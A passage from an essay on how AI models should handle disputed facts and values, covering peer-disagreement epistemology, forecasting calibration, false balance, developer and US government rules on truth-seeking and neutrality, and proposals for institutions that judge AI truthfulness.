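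Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose two people study the same data, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly says 20%, while the other misreads the data and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, whatever the data showed. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, their opinions count alongside the data, so the person who read it correctly needn't move as far. This is difficult to apply because the person who misread the data also thinks she read it correctly.

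Christensen argues that we should judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. We can still dismiss some answers. If the friend says that each of them owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the friend has plainly miscalculated.

The two views differ less when there are many judges. Kelly accepts that the agreement of enough independent people can outweigh one person's reading of the data. A model that gives a claim a 30% probability when nearly all specialists accept it should therefore usually move its estimate most of the way towards theirs. It has a better reason to keep its own estimate if it has found something a specialist could check, such as an arithmetic error or evidence that several studies used the same faulty data. Its agreement with specialists adds little support for the claim, because it learned much of what it knows from their writing.

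The equal weight view gives little guidance on moral and political disputes. Elga observes that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as an equally good judge. The same is probably true of people who disagree about fair taxation.

Models may also be poor at estimating probabilities. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports how well eight models forecast events, using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.20 and 0.27, so the worst did slightly worse than always answering "50%", while a crowd of people scored 0.15. Training a model on this score improved its forecasts, and newer models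 may do better.

The result also depends on the model's starting probability. If the model gives the minister's resignation a 10% chance before reading the reports, three independent websites and the agency's denial raise this only to 44%, not 88%. A model that states a probability should therefore also give its main reasons, so that a user who would have started with a different one can adjust the result.

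### Taking no side

An assistant with millions of users could shift public opinion if it promoted its own views, and a mistake in those views would reach all of its users. It also has no expertise that entitles it to settle questions of values. It can respect people's ability to think for themselves by giving the best arguments on each side and letting them decide.

This approach suits the claim about fair taxation, but the model still has to choose which facts to include. Federal income tax falls more heavily on high earners than payroll and sales taxes do, so quoting only the 40% figure would favour one side. A neutral answer would also give the share of all taxes that high earners pay, and explain that some people judge fairness by the amount paid and others by what a person has left.

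Applying the same approach to the vaccine produces *false balance*, which makes a question seem open when the evidence has largely settled it. In *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Readers could easily have concluded that climate scientists were evenly divided.

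Never taking sides also rewards people who create disputes. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product". The company didn't need to prove that smoking was safe if it could persuade people that the question was still open. A model that became neutral whenever someone objected would help such a campaign.

OpenAI came close to this mistake in 2024 in its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the assistant states the scientific consensus but adds that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade the user. Mettler and Mondak criticise people for giving much the same reply about the unemployment rate.

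The best policy is probably to treat factual claims and value disputes differently. For factual claims, a model should weigh the evidence, count independent agreement among experts as very strong evidence, and name its sources so that users can check them. For value disputes, it should give the relevant facts and the main arguments without taking a side. It must first recognise which kind of dispute it faces, which many people in the fact-opinion surveys found difficult.

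### What developers and governments have written down

The main published rules combine the standards in different ways. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of OpenAI's rules in October 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", for language models that US federal agencies buy.

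| Rules | Disputed facts | Disputed values | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Be objective, and open about what the model doesn't know | Give both sides by default | A user or developer can explicitly request a particular viewpoint |
| Anthropic | Match confidence to the evidence, even against official bodies | Give balanced information and no unsolicited political opinions | A business using the model can request one-sided material, for example for debate practice |
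| US government | Be truthful, and admit uncertainty when reliable information conflicts | Be neutral and nonpartisan | Users can ask for ideological judgements, and developers can include them if users can readily see them |

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes objectivity as the default, under the heading "Seek the truth together". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the current version of the Spec lets a model adopt a particular viewpoint if someone explicitly asks for it, but not merely because the user would probably like to hear it.

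In one example from the new Spec, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits the power of federal agencies. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should still give both sides' arguments. The bad answer states only that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

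This example is easy because each side has a respectable argument. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A harder example would be a user who once mentioned distrusting vaccines and now asks whether they cause autism. Giving both sides equal space would mislead that user, even if the model weren't trying to please them.

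Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty. It also asks for accuracy on politically sensitive subjects, and for several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Under these rules, Claude should tell a user that the evidence is strongly against a link between vaccines and autism, even if a government website says otherwise. Allowing a model to disagree with official bodies could do harm, though, if it wrongly concluded that it had found a flaw in the consensus.

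Anthropic is also wary of Claude promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike. This concern applies to correct answers too. If a million people accept that the Earth is round only because the same assistant told them so, they will have no way to tell when it says something false. The assistant can reduce this risk by showing people the evidence, without pretending that the question is unsettled.

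All these rules describe how models should behave, and their actual behaviour can differ. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. OpenAI also publishes compliance tests, but says its set of test questions is small compared with the range of the rules.

The federal order requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and forbids developers to build in partisan judgements that users can't readily see. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the system. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy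 and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

Some of the order's complaints are about factual accuracy, such as its example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion. Psychologists have run many experiments on unconscious bias and disagree about what the results mean. A model that summarised this research accurately would meet the first principle, but an official could still think it violated the second. The guidance mostly asks vendors for documents and doesn't give officials a way to decide which side of such a dispute is right.

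### Who would judge truthfulness?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more general approach that would hold AI systems responsible for *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Nobody would need to show that the system intended to deceive, which avoids the dispute about whether models have intentions. Institutions would test systems before release and investigate complaints afterwards, and the standard could become stricter as the technology improved.

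Under this standard, a current model would be negligent if it told a user that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because it could easily have found the contrary evidence. A model that wrongly reported the minister's resignation might not be negligent if it had looked for signs of copying and stated how unsure it was. On the minimum wage, a model could avoid negligence by describing the disagreement accurately. The system would not cover the claim about fair taxation unless the model supported its answer with false figures.

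The main objection is that whoever controls the institution could use it to suppress true statements. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and turn truthfulness rules into censorship and propaganda. Without openly banning anything, a government could appoint judges who found that its critics' claims were "unacceptably likely to be false", and developers would train their models to avoid those claims.

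Leaving the matter to developers is also risky, because companies can have political or commercial reasons to favour some answers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where they didn't. A survey is a reasonable way to learn what people want from an assistant, but it can't settle factual questions such as whether a vaccine causes autism.

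Capture is easier to detect when outsiders can check the evaluators' verdicts. An institution could judge only specific claims that records or measurements can settle, publish its reasons and allow appeals to a body it doesn't control. It could also have outsiders independently check a random sample of its verdicts. But an institution limited to such claims would have little to contribute on difficult questions, such as how a minimum wage affects employment, where users most need help and evaluators have the most room for bias.

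Several competing evaluators would be safer than one, provided they didn't rely on the same evidence. If every developer trained its models to satisfy a single institution, that institution's mistakes would spread to all the models.
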